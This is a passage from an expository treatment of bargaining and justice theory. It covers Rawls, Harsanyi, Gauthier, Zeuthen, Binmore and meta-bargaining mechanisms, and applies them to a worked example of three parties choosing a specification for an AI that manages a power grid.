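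Publicity also affects stability, meaning whether people who grow up under a principle come to support it. Rawls relies on a psychological law that people grow attached to whatever supports their own good. Under his principles, everyone can see that the arrangements benefit them. Under the utilitarian rule, the losers will stay loyal only if they identify strongly with the good of others, and he doubts that a society can count on so much sympathy. He offers this claim about human psychology as common sense rather than as the result of any study.

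The argument from reciprocity bears most directly on the difference principle. The parties start from equal shares, because no one can expect more than that and no one has a reason to take less. They then allow inequalities that benefit everyone. Moving from Equal to Incentives gives the better-off half 6 more and the worse-off half 3 more, and nobody who sets envy aside will object. But Growth is also better than Equal for both halves, so this reasoning alone is not enough to choose between Incentives and Growth. Rawls needs the stricter condition he later stated, that the better-off may at no point be better off to the detriment of those who have less. Growth fails this condition because the better-off half gains 14 over Incentives while the worse-off half loses 2. The condition is attractive, but someone who thinks a gain of 14 can outweigh a loss of 2 has no reason to accept it.

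### Average utility with a guaranteed minimum

So far we have compared the two principles with the plain average principle, which is easy to argue against because it permits Bonded. A stronger rival keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees everyone a minimum income, and then maximizes average utility. With a minimum of 8, it selects Growth. Rawls called this mixed view the principle of restricted utility, and by 2001 he regarded it as the strongest utilitarian alternative.

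With the guarantee, nobody can lose their freedom or fall into destitution under either view. The comparison is therefore harder for Rawls, because the third maximin condition no longer holds. He left probability out of the discussion altogether and made three main objections to the mixed view.

Rawls's first objection to maximizing average utility was that the principle is vague. Finding the highest average requires comparing people's utility, and reasonable people will disagree about those comparisons. Rawls warns that this makes it easier for those in strong positions to advance their interests unjustly without anyone being able to prove it. The difference principle only requires identifying the least advantaged group and finding out what would improve its position.

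He also asked how anyone would set the minimum. In *A Theory of Justice* he suggested that people who adjust it by intuition may be following the difference principle without realizing it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that people could define the minimum without that principle, as enough to meet the basic needs of a decent human life. Rawls accepted this and withdrew the suggestion.

Rawls was left with a revised argument from the strains of commitment. He granted that a minimum covering basic needs would prevent the bitterness that leads to revolt. But people can also become withdrawn and cynical, and stop thinking of their society's principles as their own. He thought the least advantaged would see themselves as full members only if the minimum was based on an idea of reciprocity. He admitted that this argument was less clear and decisive than the one against the plain average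 principle, and that the two minimums might be close in practice.

His caution was justified, because the argument doesn't establish how large a gap makes people feel shut out of a society. People with 11 might feel shut out when others have 30, but they might also feel shut out with 13 when others have 16. The case for the liberties and some guaranteed minimum is strong, but the case for making that minimum as high as possible, however much everyone else loses, depends on accepting Rawls's idea of reciprocity.

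### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked both uses of maximin. To argue against it as a rule for uncertain choices, he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job, and it would likewise forbid ever crossing a street.

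This example is a weak objection to Rawls, who had already denied that maximin was a general guide. The New Yorker has good evidence about the risk of flying and cares a great deal about the better job, so the first two of Rawls's conditions fail. Harsanyi's more important claim was that maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same choices. Rawls later said that the two rules were compatible in the original position, so he and Harsanyi disagreed less on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests.

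Harsanyi's moral examples are about the difference principle itself. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live several more months with the drug. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the cancer patient should get the drug, being less fortunate, while under common sense and the utilitarian rule the otherwise healthy patient should get it.

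Harsanyi may be misapplying the principle. Maximin compares the worst position under each option, whoever occupies it, and here the patient who goes without the drug dies of pneumonia in either case. If the two deaths are equally bad, the options tie. Rawls favors the usual tie-break, which is to compare the next-worst-off person under each option. That person gets the drug and has either a normal life or a few more months, so the rule gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient. Maximin favors the cancer patient, as Harsanyi claims, only if the cancer patient would be worse off dying now than the other patient would be.

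His remaining examples avoid this problem, because the same person is worst off whatever happens. In one, a society has a surplus that it cannot divide. It can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give remedial training to someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle requires the remedial training. In the most extreme example, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but paying for it would deprive some of the most brilliant people of higher education. The principle requires the treatment no matter how many students lose their places.

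Rawls replied in 1974 that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", a line Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. Rawls said it was never meant for deciding how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He asked whether morality changed at some number of people, and he pointed out that the same choices arise on a large scale. A country has to decide whether its medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

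The question about numbers does not address the strongest part of the reply. Rawls distinguishes the institutions that frame people's whole lives from the decisions made within them. Even a small country has a basic structure, which a very large hospital lacks. It is reasonable to use one principle for a tax system and another for an emergency ward. But the enlarged examples still count, because a national health or education budget looks very much like part of the basic structure.

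Rawls has two further defenses, and each has a drawback. First, he defines the least advantaged as the people with the fewest primary goods, which in practice mostly means those with low income and wealth. A rich cancer patient is not among them, so the difference principle gives that patient no priority. This definition avoids the counterexamples by leaving out illness and disability, which a theory of justice can hardly ignore permanently.

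The other defense is that such extreme trade-offs will not arise. Rawls discusses the complaint that, under his principle, a gain of a billion dollars for the better-off could be just or unjust depending on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answers that equal liberties and open competition prevent such cases in practice. He may be right, but he criticizes utilitarians for much the same argument when they say that slavery would never maximize happiness. Arrow, whom Harsanyi quotes, thought that maximin would have unacceptable consequences if it "really differed" from utilitarianism, and Harsanyi believed that it sometimes does.

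Harsanyi did think maximin was useful in practice as an approximation, because it requires less information about people's utilities. If a study based on maximin finds that the top income tax rate should be 50%, a utilitarian can infer that it should be no higher, and probably a little lower.

### What carries over to AI specifications

Rawls's theory does not directly support maximin's choice of Even on the grid, because the numbers there are utilities. Sen, as Manski recounts, used the word "welfarism" for approaches that consider only people's welfare. Rawls's approach is not welfarist. Suppose C's utility under Fast is only 1 because C wants to heat an outdoor swimming pool all winter. Maximin on utilities still gives C priority. A Rawlsian would instead compare how many hours of reliable supply each district gets and at what price, and might find that C was not the worst-off.

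Whether Rawls's conditions for cautious reasoning hold depends on facts that are not in the table. The case against Fast is strong if a utility of 1 means a house without heat in January, but weak if it means a slightly higher bill. The rival rule, which maximizes the sum subject to a guaranteed minimum, also applies here. It selects Middle if the minimum is 3, and Even only if the minimum is higher. Rawls's arguments are least decisive for choices like the move from Middle to Even, in which A and B each lose two units and C gains one.

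Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment applies better here. All three parties prefer the 60–40 lottery between Fast and Local to Even, so expected utility alone cannot easily justify choosing Even. But Rawls says that the need to keep an agreement "excludes a certain kind of randomizing". Whoever lost the draw would have to live with a utility of 1, and might try to block or evade the specification. This argument is strongest when the specification will be hard to change, because parties who can renegotiate every year are not committing themselves for life.

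Rawls also replied to Harsanyi that maximin was not meant for every rule an organization adopts, whatever its scale. A specification for one regional grid may be closer to a hospital's treatment policy than to a constitution. His argument for maximin would apply more naturally to an AI system that controlled access to work, credit or medical care across a whole country, where people could not easily opt out. Even for the grid, the parties could borrow his priority of liberty. They could forbid the system from cutting off a district because of how its residents vote, and apply an aggregation rule only to specifications that met this condition.

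## Gauthier's view: bargainers who know who they are accept minimax relative concession

Rawls took Braithwaite's two musicians as a warning against letting bargaining decide what is just. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried instead to derive justice from bargaining. His parties bargain without a veil of ignorance. They know their talents, their interests and what they could get elsewhere, and they need not care about each other. He argued that they will still reach a fair division if they bargain rationally. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), his rule, minimax relative concession, would let Matthew, the trumpeter, play 56% of the time, whereas the Nash rule would give him 93%.

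*Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier 1979) introduces the problem with several factories that discharge waste into the air. Each saves money this way, but the pollution costs them more in total than a cleaner method would. They could all gain by agreeing to stop, but those that suffer little from the smoke or would pay a lot for the cleaner method will want compensation. Many different payments would leave every factory better off, so the factories need a rule for choosing among the possible agreements. Gauthier's account of justice applies only to gains like these, which people can make only by cooperating. *Bargaining for Justice* (Hardin 2009) therefore calls it a partial theory.

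### Claims and concessions

A party's claim is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody else worse off than no agreement would. Its relative concession under a given option is

(claim − payoff) / (claim − disagreement payoff).

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets its whole claim and 1 if it gains nothing by agreeing. To apply minimax relative concession, we find the largest relative concession under each option and pick the option where it is smallest. On the grid, where everyone gets 0 from disagreement, the claims are 10, 8 and 12.

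| Specification | A concedes | B concedes | C concedes | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Even | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Local | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.90 |

Even wins, as it did under maximin, but for a different reason. All three parties get 4 under Even, and C concedes the most only because C could have had 12. Multiplying C's utilities by ten doesn't change the table, because the top and bottom of C's fraction both grow tenfold. The parties can therefore use the rule without deciding how C's units compare with anyone else's, but they must accept that giving up two-thirds of one's possible gain is a bigger concession than giving up 60% of it.

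The share a party concedes and the share it gains add up to 1, so making the largest concession as small as possible also makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible. Gauthier calls the second goal maximin relative benefit and regards it as a principle of fairness, so in his view rational bargaining and justice coincide. His rule also has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the parties count gains or concessions. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, points out that Nash's axioms lead to one result when negotiators count gains over no agreement and another when they count sacrifices from an ideal.

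### Why refusing would be irrational

The argument in the 1979 paper has four steps:

1. Everyone can gain from an agreement, so it is rational to reach one.
2. Every agreement requires someone to concede at least the minimax, which is 0.67 on the grid.
3. The parties are equally rational, so if it is irrational for one of them to concede that much, it is irrational for all of them. There would then be no agreement, which contradicts the first step. Each party must therefore be willing to concede up to 0.67.
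4. The parties can agree without anyone conceding more than 0.67, and it is irrational to concede more than necessary. They therefore settle on Even.

C can reject Middle because it would require C to concede 0.75, when nobody needs to concede more than 0.67. A would prefer Middle but has no matching complaint about Even. To hold out for Middle, A would have to refuse a concession of 0.60 while expecting C, who is just as rational, to accept one of 0.75. This is the most attractive part of Gauthier's case, because it requires no sympathy between the parties, no pretence of ignorance and no judgment about who is better off.

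It does require A to accept the fractions as the right measure. A could answer that C was never going to get 12, and that falling short of an unrealistic hope is not much of a sacrifice. Uzan-Milofsky raises a broader doubt about the third step. Gauthier's bargainers know everything about one another, never bluff or threaten, and are assumed to want cooperation about equally. Real parties may differ greatly in how much they need a deal. On this reading, Gauthier assumed impartiality in his description of a rational person and then derived it as a conclusion.

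### How much depends on the claims

Suppose that engineers rule out Local. The most C could now get is 4, so C's claim falls from 12 to 4. C's concession under Middle drops to 0.25, and the largest concessions become 0.75 for Fast, 0.40 for Middle and 0.60 for Even. Middle now wins, and C loses a unit because the engineers removed an option that nobody was going to choose.

A defender could say that Local was evidence of how much C stood to gain from cooperating, so C's case is weaker without it. That is reasonable when nature fixes the options, but people write the list of specifications for a power grid. If A got a fifth specification onto the original list, worth 20 to A and 0.1 each to B and C, A's claim would double. A's concession under Even would rise to 0.80, so Middle would win with a largest concession of 0.75. A would gain two units, even though the added specification had no chance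 of winning.

As Uzan-Milofsky explains, Gauthier does not let anyone claim a share of a surplus that they did not help to create. So C could count the 12 units from Local only to the extent that C helps produce them. But the parties would have to agree on who contributes what to each specification before they could calculate anything, and with so much at stake they would have plenty of reason to disagree.

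### Two parties, and more than two

When there are two parties and lotteries are available, Gauthier's principle gives the same result as a rule that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* sets out both this rule and Nash's. To apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, we draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, where both parties would get their whole claims, and choose the last feasible point on it. Everywhere on that line, the two parties have conceded the same fraction. Moving along the frontier from the chosen point would reduce one party's concession but increase the other's.

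Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's requirements of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a form of monotonicity. Suppose that two parties can have (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any mixture of these, and would get nothing from disagreement. Both rules pick (75, 75). If (100, 70) is added, then whatever the first party gets, the second can get at least as much as before. But the Nash rule moves to (100, 70), so the second party loses 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to about (77, 77). If new opportunities should never hurt the party whose prospects they improve, this result favors Gauthier's view.

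With three parties, insisting on equal concessions can rule out every agreement. Suppose a town can extend one power line, either to A's district or to B's, and C earns the same fee for building it in either place. A and B each value the line at 1, and C values the fee at 1. The parties could toss a coin, which would give A and B ½ each and C 1. For all three to concede the same fraction, C would have to throw away half the fee. If C has no way to do that, the only outcome with equal concessions is no agreement.

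Gauthier avoids this result because he asks only that the largest concession be as small as possible, which leads to the coin toss. (If lotteries were available on the grid, his principle would also pick something very close to a coin toss there, between Fast and Local, with A and C each conceding about 45% and B about 44%.) But if C could throw away half the fee, the principle as stated would rank that outcome equal to the coin toss, since A and B concede half either way. It needs a tie-break, such as comparing the next-largest concession.

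In a larger group, some members can also make a separate deal. If A and B could connect their two districts and get 5 each without C, they would have no reason to accept 4 each under Even. The formula leaves this out because it includes only what each party would get alone.

### A rival account of concession

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested a different method, later developed by Harsanyi, that decides who should concede by comparing how much risk each party is prepared to take. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) defines a party's risk limit as the highest chance of a breakdown it would accept to pursue its own proposal rather than accept the other side's. The party with the lower limit has less reason to hold out, so it makes the next concession.

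In a bargain between A and C alone, A first proposes Fast and C proposes Local. A would get 10 from its own proposal and 1 from C's, so it would risk up to a 0.90 probability of breakdown before accepting Local. C would get 12 from its own proposal and 1 from A's, so it would risk up to 0.92. A's limit is lower, so A gives way and proposes Middle. The limits are now 0.83 for A and 0.75 for C, so C gives way and proposes Even. The limits then fall to 0.33 for A and 0.25 for C, so C gives way again and they settle on Middle. Gauthier's principle would have chosen Even for the same pair.

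This procedure leads to the Nash rule for a simple reason. Let A's proposal give the two parties (a₁, c₁) and C's give them (a₂, c₂), with 0 for each if they disagree. A has the lower limit when

(a₁ − a₂)/a₁ < (c₂ − c₁)/c₂,

which is the same as a₁c₁ < a₂c₂. The party whose proposal has the smaller product always gives way, until one of them proposes the option with the largest. The products for A and C are 10 for Fast, 18 for Middle, 16 for Even and 12 for Local.

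In the first round, the risk limits are the same fractions that Gauthier uses. After that they differ, because Zeuthen recalculates the fractions from the latest proposals, while Gauthier always measures from the original claims. Zeuthen's fractions have a clear meaning, since they describe a party's attitude to a gamble it faces at that moment. It is harder to see why A, having already moved to Middle, should still care how far C is from 12.

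### Binmore's criticism

The economist Ken Binmore made the most thorough criticism of Gauthier's theory of bargaining. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) denies that any principle of rational bargaining holds regardless of the procedure. He thinks we should first describe the moves the parties can make, then work out which ones self-interested parties would choose.

His preferred procedure comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two parties take turns making offers until one accepts, and delay makes every deal less valuable. Suppose they are dividing 100 and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%. The first party will offer 47.4 and keep 52.6. The second could refuse and keep 52.6 in the next round, but that is worth only 47.4 now, so the second accepts. If each round of delay reduces the value by only 1%, the division is 50.25 to 49.75. The Nash rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky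 rule both give an equal split here. When the two rules give different results, the outcome of the game approaches the Nash rule's result as the delays become very short, provided that the parties are equally patient. A more patient party does better.

Binmore also thinks that Gauthier's first stage, in which the parties state their claims, serves no purpose. Fully informed people already know what everyone could claim, so he sees little reason why stating the claims should affect the result. On equal rationality, he grants that no rational person would expect another to do what they would refuse to do in the same situation. But Gauthier treats two situations as the same whenever the fractions are equal, and Binmore finds no defense of that assumption in the book.

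There are in fact procedures that lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The economist Hervé Moulin devised one in 1984, in which the parties first bid for the right to make a proposal. Binmore considers it too artificial, since it needs a referee to run lotteries and something to make the parties obey. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn built a game that includes both Moulin's and Harsanyi's ideas:

1. Both parties state claims.
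2. Each names the probability of breakdown with which it will resist an ultimatum.
3. The party that named the lower probability proposes a compromise.
4. The other party accepts it, or insists on its own claim and risks a breakdown.

If the parties cannot retreat from their claims later, they hold back at the start to avoid a weak position, and the result is the Nash rule's. If they can retreat as far as they like, they lose nothing by claiming the maximum, and they end up at the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. Gauthier's principle therefore has some support from game theory, but only for certain procedures, and A and C would have reason to disagree about which procedure to use. (Game theorists have also designed mechanisms in which the parties propose whole bargaining rules.)

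Binmore's criticism seems decisive against the claim that rationality alone picks out minimax relative concession. It does not show that the Nash rule is fair, and Binmore says the rule has "no merit as an ethical concept". He uses the rule to predict what self-interested people would agree to.

Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* defends the Nash rule as fair. In his example, with payoffs multiplied by 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives two parties about 78 and 69, although they could have had 72.5 and 80. An arbitrator who didn't mind which party was which should prefer the second result, because 80 beats 78 and 72.5 beats 69. This comparison makes sense only if the parties' units are comparable, which an arbitrator may be unable to check. Mariotti proves that the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that never selects a result open to this objection, whatever the true units are. However,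 the Nash rule gives the parties 62.5 and 100 in the same example, and someone who cares most about the party with less could reasonably prefer 78 and 69.

### A starting point without coercion

These calculations all start from the disagreement point, so a party can improve its result by making disagreement worse for someone else. Suppose A controls the main switch and could black out C's district if the talks failed, leaving C with −4. C's possible gain now runs from −4 to 12, and C concedes only 0.56 under Middle. That is now the largest concession under Middle, and it is smaller than the 0.60 A still concedes under Even, so the bargainers choose Middle and A gains two units from its threat.

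Gauthier rules this out with the Lockean proviso, a condition adapted from John Locke's theory of property. According to Uzan-Milofsky, the proviso forbids making others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Others are worse off if they fare worse than they would have in one's absence. Without A, C would have had 0, so C bargains from 0 and the group returns to Even.

Gauthier's 1979 paper shows why he needed the proviso. He imagines a planet with two islands. The Purple People run a just and prosperous society on one, and the Green People on the other are close to collapse. The Purples could kill all the Greens and take their resources without any risk. If the Purples have nothing to gain from cooperating, minimax relative concession gives them no reason not to do so. Gauthier thought the killing would plainly be wrong, but admitted that without something like the proviso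 he saw no defense against a Purple who favored it.

By 1986 he was arguing that the proviso was rational as well as fair. He thought people seek out partners who keep fair agreements and shut out those they expect to cheat. Victims of force or fraud also have little reason to keep the bargain that follows. This may explain why A should not threaten C, if A will need C's cooperation for years, but it doesn't help the Greens, who have no cooperation to withhold. Binmore finds Gauthier's criteria for the starting point ad hoc, and denies that people can bind themselves to keep agreements without enforcement. He also rejects Gauthier's argument that threats are idle because rational people would never carry them out, because what people agree to depends on what they expect to happen if they fail to agree, even if they always reach agreement.

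The proviso leaves honest advantages in place, and these can have a surprisingly large effect on the outcome. Suppose again that C owns generators and would get 2.5 without an agreement. Fast would leave C worse off than that, so A and B can no longer claim 10 and 8, and the most either can claim is 6. The largest concession is now 0.83 under Local, 0.84 under Even and 0.95 under Middle. Local wins narrowly, and A and B get 1 each. Under the Nash rule, the same generators changed the choice only from Middle to Even.

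### What Gauthier gave up and what he kept

Uzan-Milofsky reports that from 1993 Gauthier no longer defended *Morals by Agreement* in detail, and that he had by then abandoned several of its main points. He still believed that morality could rest on agreement, but he moved away from bargainers who maximize utility and divide a surplus, and became more interested in how people might reason together about their institutions.

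In his 2013 essay "Twenty-Five On", Gauthier again defended the principle, now calling it maximin proportionate gain. He no longer claimed that the standard theory of rational choice could justify it, and Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with him that it cannot. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays, Hurley uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain the change. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if neither confessed than if both did. Under the standard theory they should confess, but the later Gauthier says that rational people should be guided by what would benefit them both, and stay silent.

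The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar view of cooperation but derived a different rule from it. In *Rational cooperation*, he argues that the Nash–Harsanyi theory bases cooperation on the reasoning of people who are not cooperating, and he recommends choosing the most egalitarian of the efficient outcomes.

Under Gauthier's new account of rationality, the grid parties would not settle for no agreement, since every party does better under any of the four specifications. The account can't be used to choose among the four, because each is efficient, so Gauthier relies on maximin proportionate gain as a standard of fairness. A party who prefers Fast can dispute that standard, and Gauthier can no longer use the orthodox theory of rational choice to show that refusing Even would be irrational.

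## Bargaining over the bargaining rule

Parties who cannot agree on a standard of fairness could bargain over the standard itself. Each would name the rule it wants, and a procedure they had all accepted beforehand, called a mechanism, would turn their choices into an outcome. Game theorists call this meta-bargaining. Most of their work covers two parties who can use lotteries, and in that case Gauthier's principle and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are the same.

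Naming a rule commits a party to more than naming a payoff does. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes a game that Nash published in 1953, in which two parties divide a pie by naming shares simultaneously. They get the shares they named if the pie is big enough, and nothing otherwise. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing only its own choice. In this game every division of the whole pie is an equilibrium, since the best reply to a demand for 90% is to demand 10%, so the game predicts very little. If the parties must name rules instead, each has to justify its demand by a rule that must also justify its demands if the problem changes.

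### Van Damme's mechanism

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, used this to get a definite result. Kıbrıs describes the mechanism, which has four steps:

1. Each party names a rule.
2. An umpire applies both rules to the problem. Each party demands the payoff that its own rule gives it.
3. If the rules pick different outcomes, the umpire removes every outcome that would give either party more than it has demanded.
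4. The umpire applies both rules to the outcomes that remain, and repeats the cut for as long as the rules disagree. The parties get the outcome on which this process converges.

The cut has some appeal on grounds of fairness, because a party that has said what it is due has little reason to complain about losing the chance to get more.

Suppose each party gets 0 if they fail to agree. The frontier of possible payoffs, with party 1's payoff written first, runs flat from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) and then falls in a straight line to (1, 0). Party 1 can get 0.5 without reducing party 2's payoff, but anything it gains beyond that reduces party 2's payoff by twice as much. The Nash rule picks (0.5, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (2/3, 2/3), because each party could get at most 1 and the rule gives both the same fraction of their maximum.

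Party 1 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and demands 2/3, while party 2 names the Nash rule and demands 1. They cannot both have what they demand, so the umpire removes every outcome that gives party 1 more than 2/3, which lowers party 1's maximum from 1 to 2/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum, so it now gives party 1 two-thirds as much as party 2 and selects (4/7, 6/7). Party 1's demand drops to 4/7, and the umpire removes every outcome that gives party 1 more than that.

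| Round | Party 1's maximum | Kalai–Smorodinsky choice | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1) |
| 2 | 2/3 | (4/7, 6/7) | (1/2, 1) |
| 3 | 4/7 | (8/15, 14/15) | (1/2, 1) |
| 4 | 8/15 | (16/31, 30/31) | (1/2, 1) |

If party 1's maximum is m, its next demand is 2m/(1 + 2m). This is smaller than m whenever m is above 1/2, so party 1's demand falls towards 1/2 and the parties end up at the Nash outcome.

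The Nash choice does not change, because the Nash rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and the umpire removes only outcomes that the rule had not selected. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves because every cut lowers party 1's maximum.

Van Damme showed that for a large class of rules the process has a definite limit, and that in equilibrium both parties name the Nash rule. Either party can secure its Nash payoff by naming that rule. If the other party asks for too much, the cuts reduce its demand, as they did party 1's, and if it asks for less, there is no conflict. Each party must therefore get at least its Nash payoff in equilibrium, and because the Nash outcome is efficient, neither can get more without leaving the other with less than its Nash payoff.

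The possible results in the example are as follows.

| | Party 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky | Party 2 names Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1) |
| Party 1 names Nash | (1/2, 2/3) | (1/2, 1) |

The parties cannot settle on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because party 2 would gain a third of a unit by switching. But once party 2 has named the Nash rule, party 1 gets 1/2 whichever rule it names, so in this one problem it could keep naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and lose nothing. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, states more exactly that the Nash rule is the only one that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

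In the bottom left of the table, party 1 names the Nash rule and party 2 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They demand and receive 1/2 and 2/3, although party 2 could have received 1 without reducing party 1's payoff. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the mechanism is therefore not Pareto efficient, and modifies it to avoid this problem while still leading to the Nash rule.

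### Rules that the cuts cannot move

The restriction to a class of rules matters because the procedure can stall without it. Suppose that party 1 names the egalitarian rule, which also picks (2/3, 2/3) here because it gives both parties equal gains, and party 2 again names the Nash rule. The umpire removes every outcome that gives party 1 more than 2/3, but neither rule's choice changes, because both rules satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Party 1 still demands 2/3 and party 2 still demands 1, so further cuts remove nothing.

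The same would happen with any two rules that satisfy this axiom, including the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. Van Damme's cuts therefore cannot settle a disagreement about the power grid between any two of these three. The cuts work against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because its outcome depends on options that nobody will choose.

If a deadlock left both parties with nothing, they would face a coordination problem. It would be an equilibrium for both to name the egalitarian rule, and also for both to name the Nash rule. Party 1 would prefer the egalitarian rule and party 2 the Nash rule, but each would rather accept the other's rule than get nothing.

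Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, tested how people play a game of this kind. Their participants faced claims problems, in which there is too little money to pay everyone what they are owed. Suppose that a bankrupt firm has 60 left and owes 30 to one creditor and 90 to another. The experiment compared three rules:

| Rule | What it does | Creditor owed 30 | Creditor owed 90 |
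|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | Pays everyone the same, up to what they are owed | 30 | 30 |
| Proportional | Pays everyone the same fraction of what they are owed | 15 | 45 |
| Constrained equal losses | Makes everyone lose the same amount, but never more than they are owed | 0 | 60 |

Participants played three games, each of which had only one equilibrium, the division recommended by a different one of these rules. They converged easily on that division every time, so the design of the game determined which rule won. In a fourth game, coordinating on any one of the rules was an equilibrium. *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* reports that the proportional rule "overwhelmingly" prevailed in that game. Most questionnaire respondents also chose it, although the 2010 version of the study notes that the framing of the questions affected their answers.

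This is mildly encouraging for Gauthier, since with two parties his principle also gives each the same fraction of their claim. But money owed is easy to see and compare, and parties bargaining over utilities may have no such obvious point of agreement. People may also expect others to choose a rule without thinking that the rule is fair.

Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes the restriction. His game works for any number of parties and lets them name any bargaining rule, so supporters of the utilitarian and maximin rules could take part, but it still leads to the Nash rule. If the three grid parties accepted lotteries, the Nash rule would give them about a 68.5% chance of Fast and otherwise Local, with expected utilities of roughly 7.2 for A, 5.8 for B and 4.5 for C. C would get about 5.3 under maximin, and A and B would get 10 and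 8 under the utilitarian rule. All three could see this in advance, so each would have a reason to look for a different game.

### Other mechanisms, other winners

The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism into one in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only equilibrium in every problem. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) reports that Chun's mechanism is not Pareto efficient either, and describes a corrected version that selects the same rule. Naeve-Steinweg modified Chun's mechanism in another way and made the egalitarian rule the only equilibrium.

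In the worked case, party 1's demand fell because each cut lowered its maximum. If the umpire had kept measuring from the original maximum of 1, party 1 would have continued to demand 2/3. A mechanism that favors the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore has to keep using the parties' original best possible payoffs, whereas van Damme's mechanism discards them in the first few rounds.

Serrano finds the same contrast in ordinary bargaining games. In Rubinstein's game, which favors the Nash rule, patient parties propose only agreements close to the final one. In Moulin's, which favors the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a party that rejects a proposal may get to dictate the outcome, so what each party could get as a dictator affects the agreement. When C counted the 12 it could have had from Local, C and A disagreed about whether such extreme possibilities should count. The choice between van Damme's mechanism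 and Chun's raises the same question less obviously.

A mechanism that favors the egalitarian rule also needs a comparison between persons, because the outcome under that rule depends on the units used to measure each party's utility. Serrano reports that any such mechanism must therefore change with the units to keep producing the egalitarian outcome. Someone has to decide which units are right before the parties start to play, although that may be much of what they disagree about.

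In the worked case, Chun's mechanism gives each party 2/3, while van Damme's gives 1/2 to party 1 and 1 to party 2. Party 1 will want Chun's and party 2 van Damme's, for the same reasons they wanted different rules. They could bargain over the mechanism, but they would need another mechanism to do that, which is the regress of rules for choosing rules.

### Building up from what both sides grant

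Raising the disagreement point can also bring two proposals together, as an alternative to cutting away high payoffs. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) takes this approach in its Minimal Agreement Procedure, which improves the disagreement point at every stage until it reaches the frontier. At each stage, the parties keep what they have already secured and bargain only over the remaining gains.

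A simple version of the idea would guarantee each party the smaller of the two payoffs that the proposals offer it. In the worked case, the proposals (2/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1) both give party 1 at least 1/2 and party 2 at least 2/3. If the parties treat (1/2, 2/3) as the new disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick (7/12, 5/6), halfway between the original proposals, which settles the dispute.

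The same method also settles the case in which van Damme's cuts got stuck. The egalitarian and Nash rules still disagree after the first guarantee, but the gap shrinks at every stage, and the parties end up at (0.6, 0.8). Unlike the cuts, though, the method is easy to exploit by naming an extreme rule, unless the parties limit which rules are allowed. If party 1 named a rule that always gives it everything and party 2 named the Nash rule, party 1's guarantee would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on, while party 2's stayed at 0.

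*A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) focuses on parties who sincerely hold different notions of fairness. Their earlier paper, *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (1995), proposed a compromise between two people's ideas of a just outcome and justified it by axioms. The 2012 mechanism, called Unanimous-Concession, surprisingly produces the Nash outcome when the parties are egalitarians of opposite kinds. One thinks the parties should gain equally over disagreement, and the other thinks they should fall equally short of the most they could have had.

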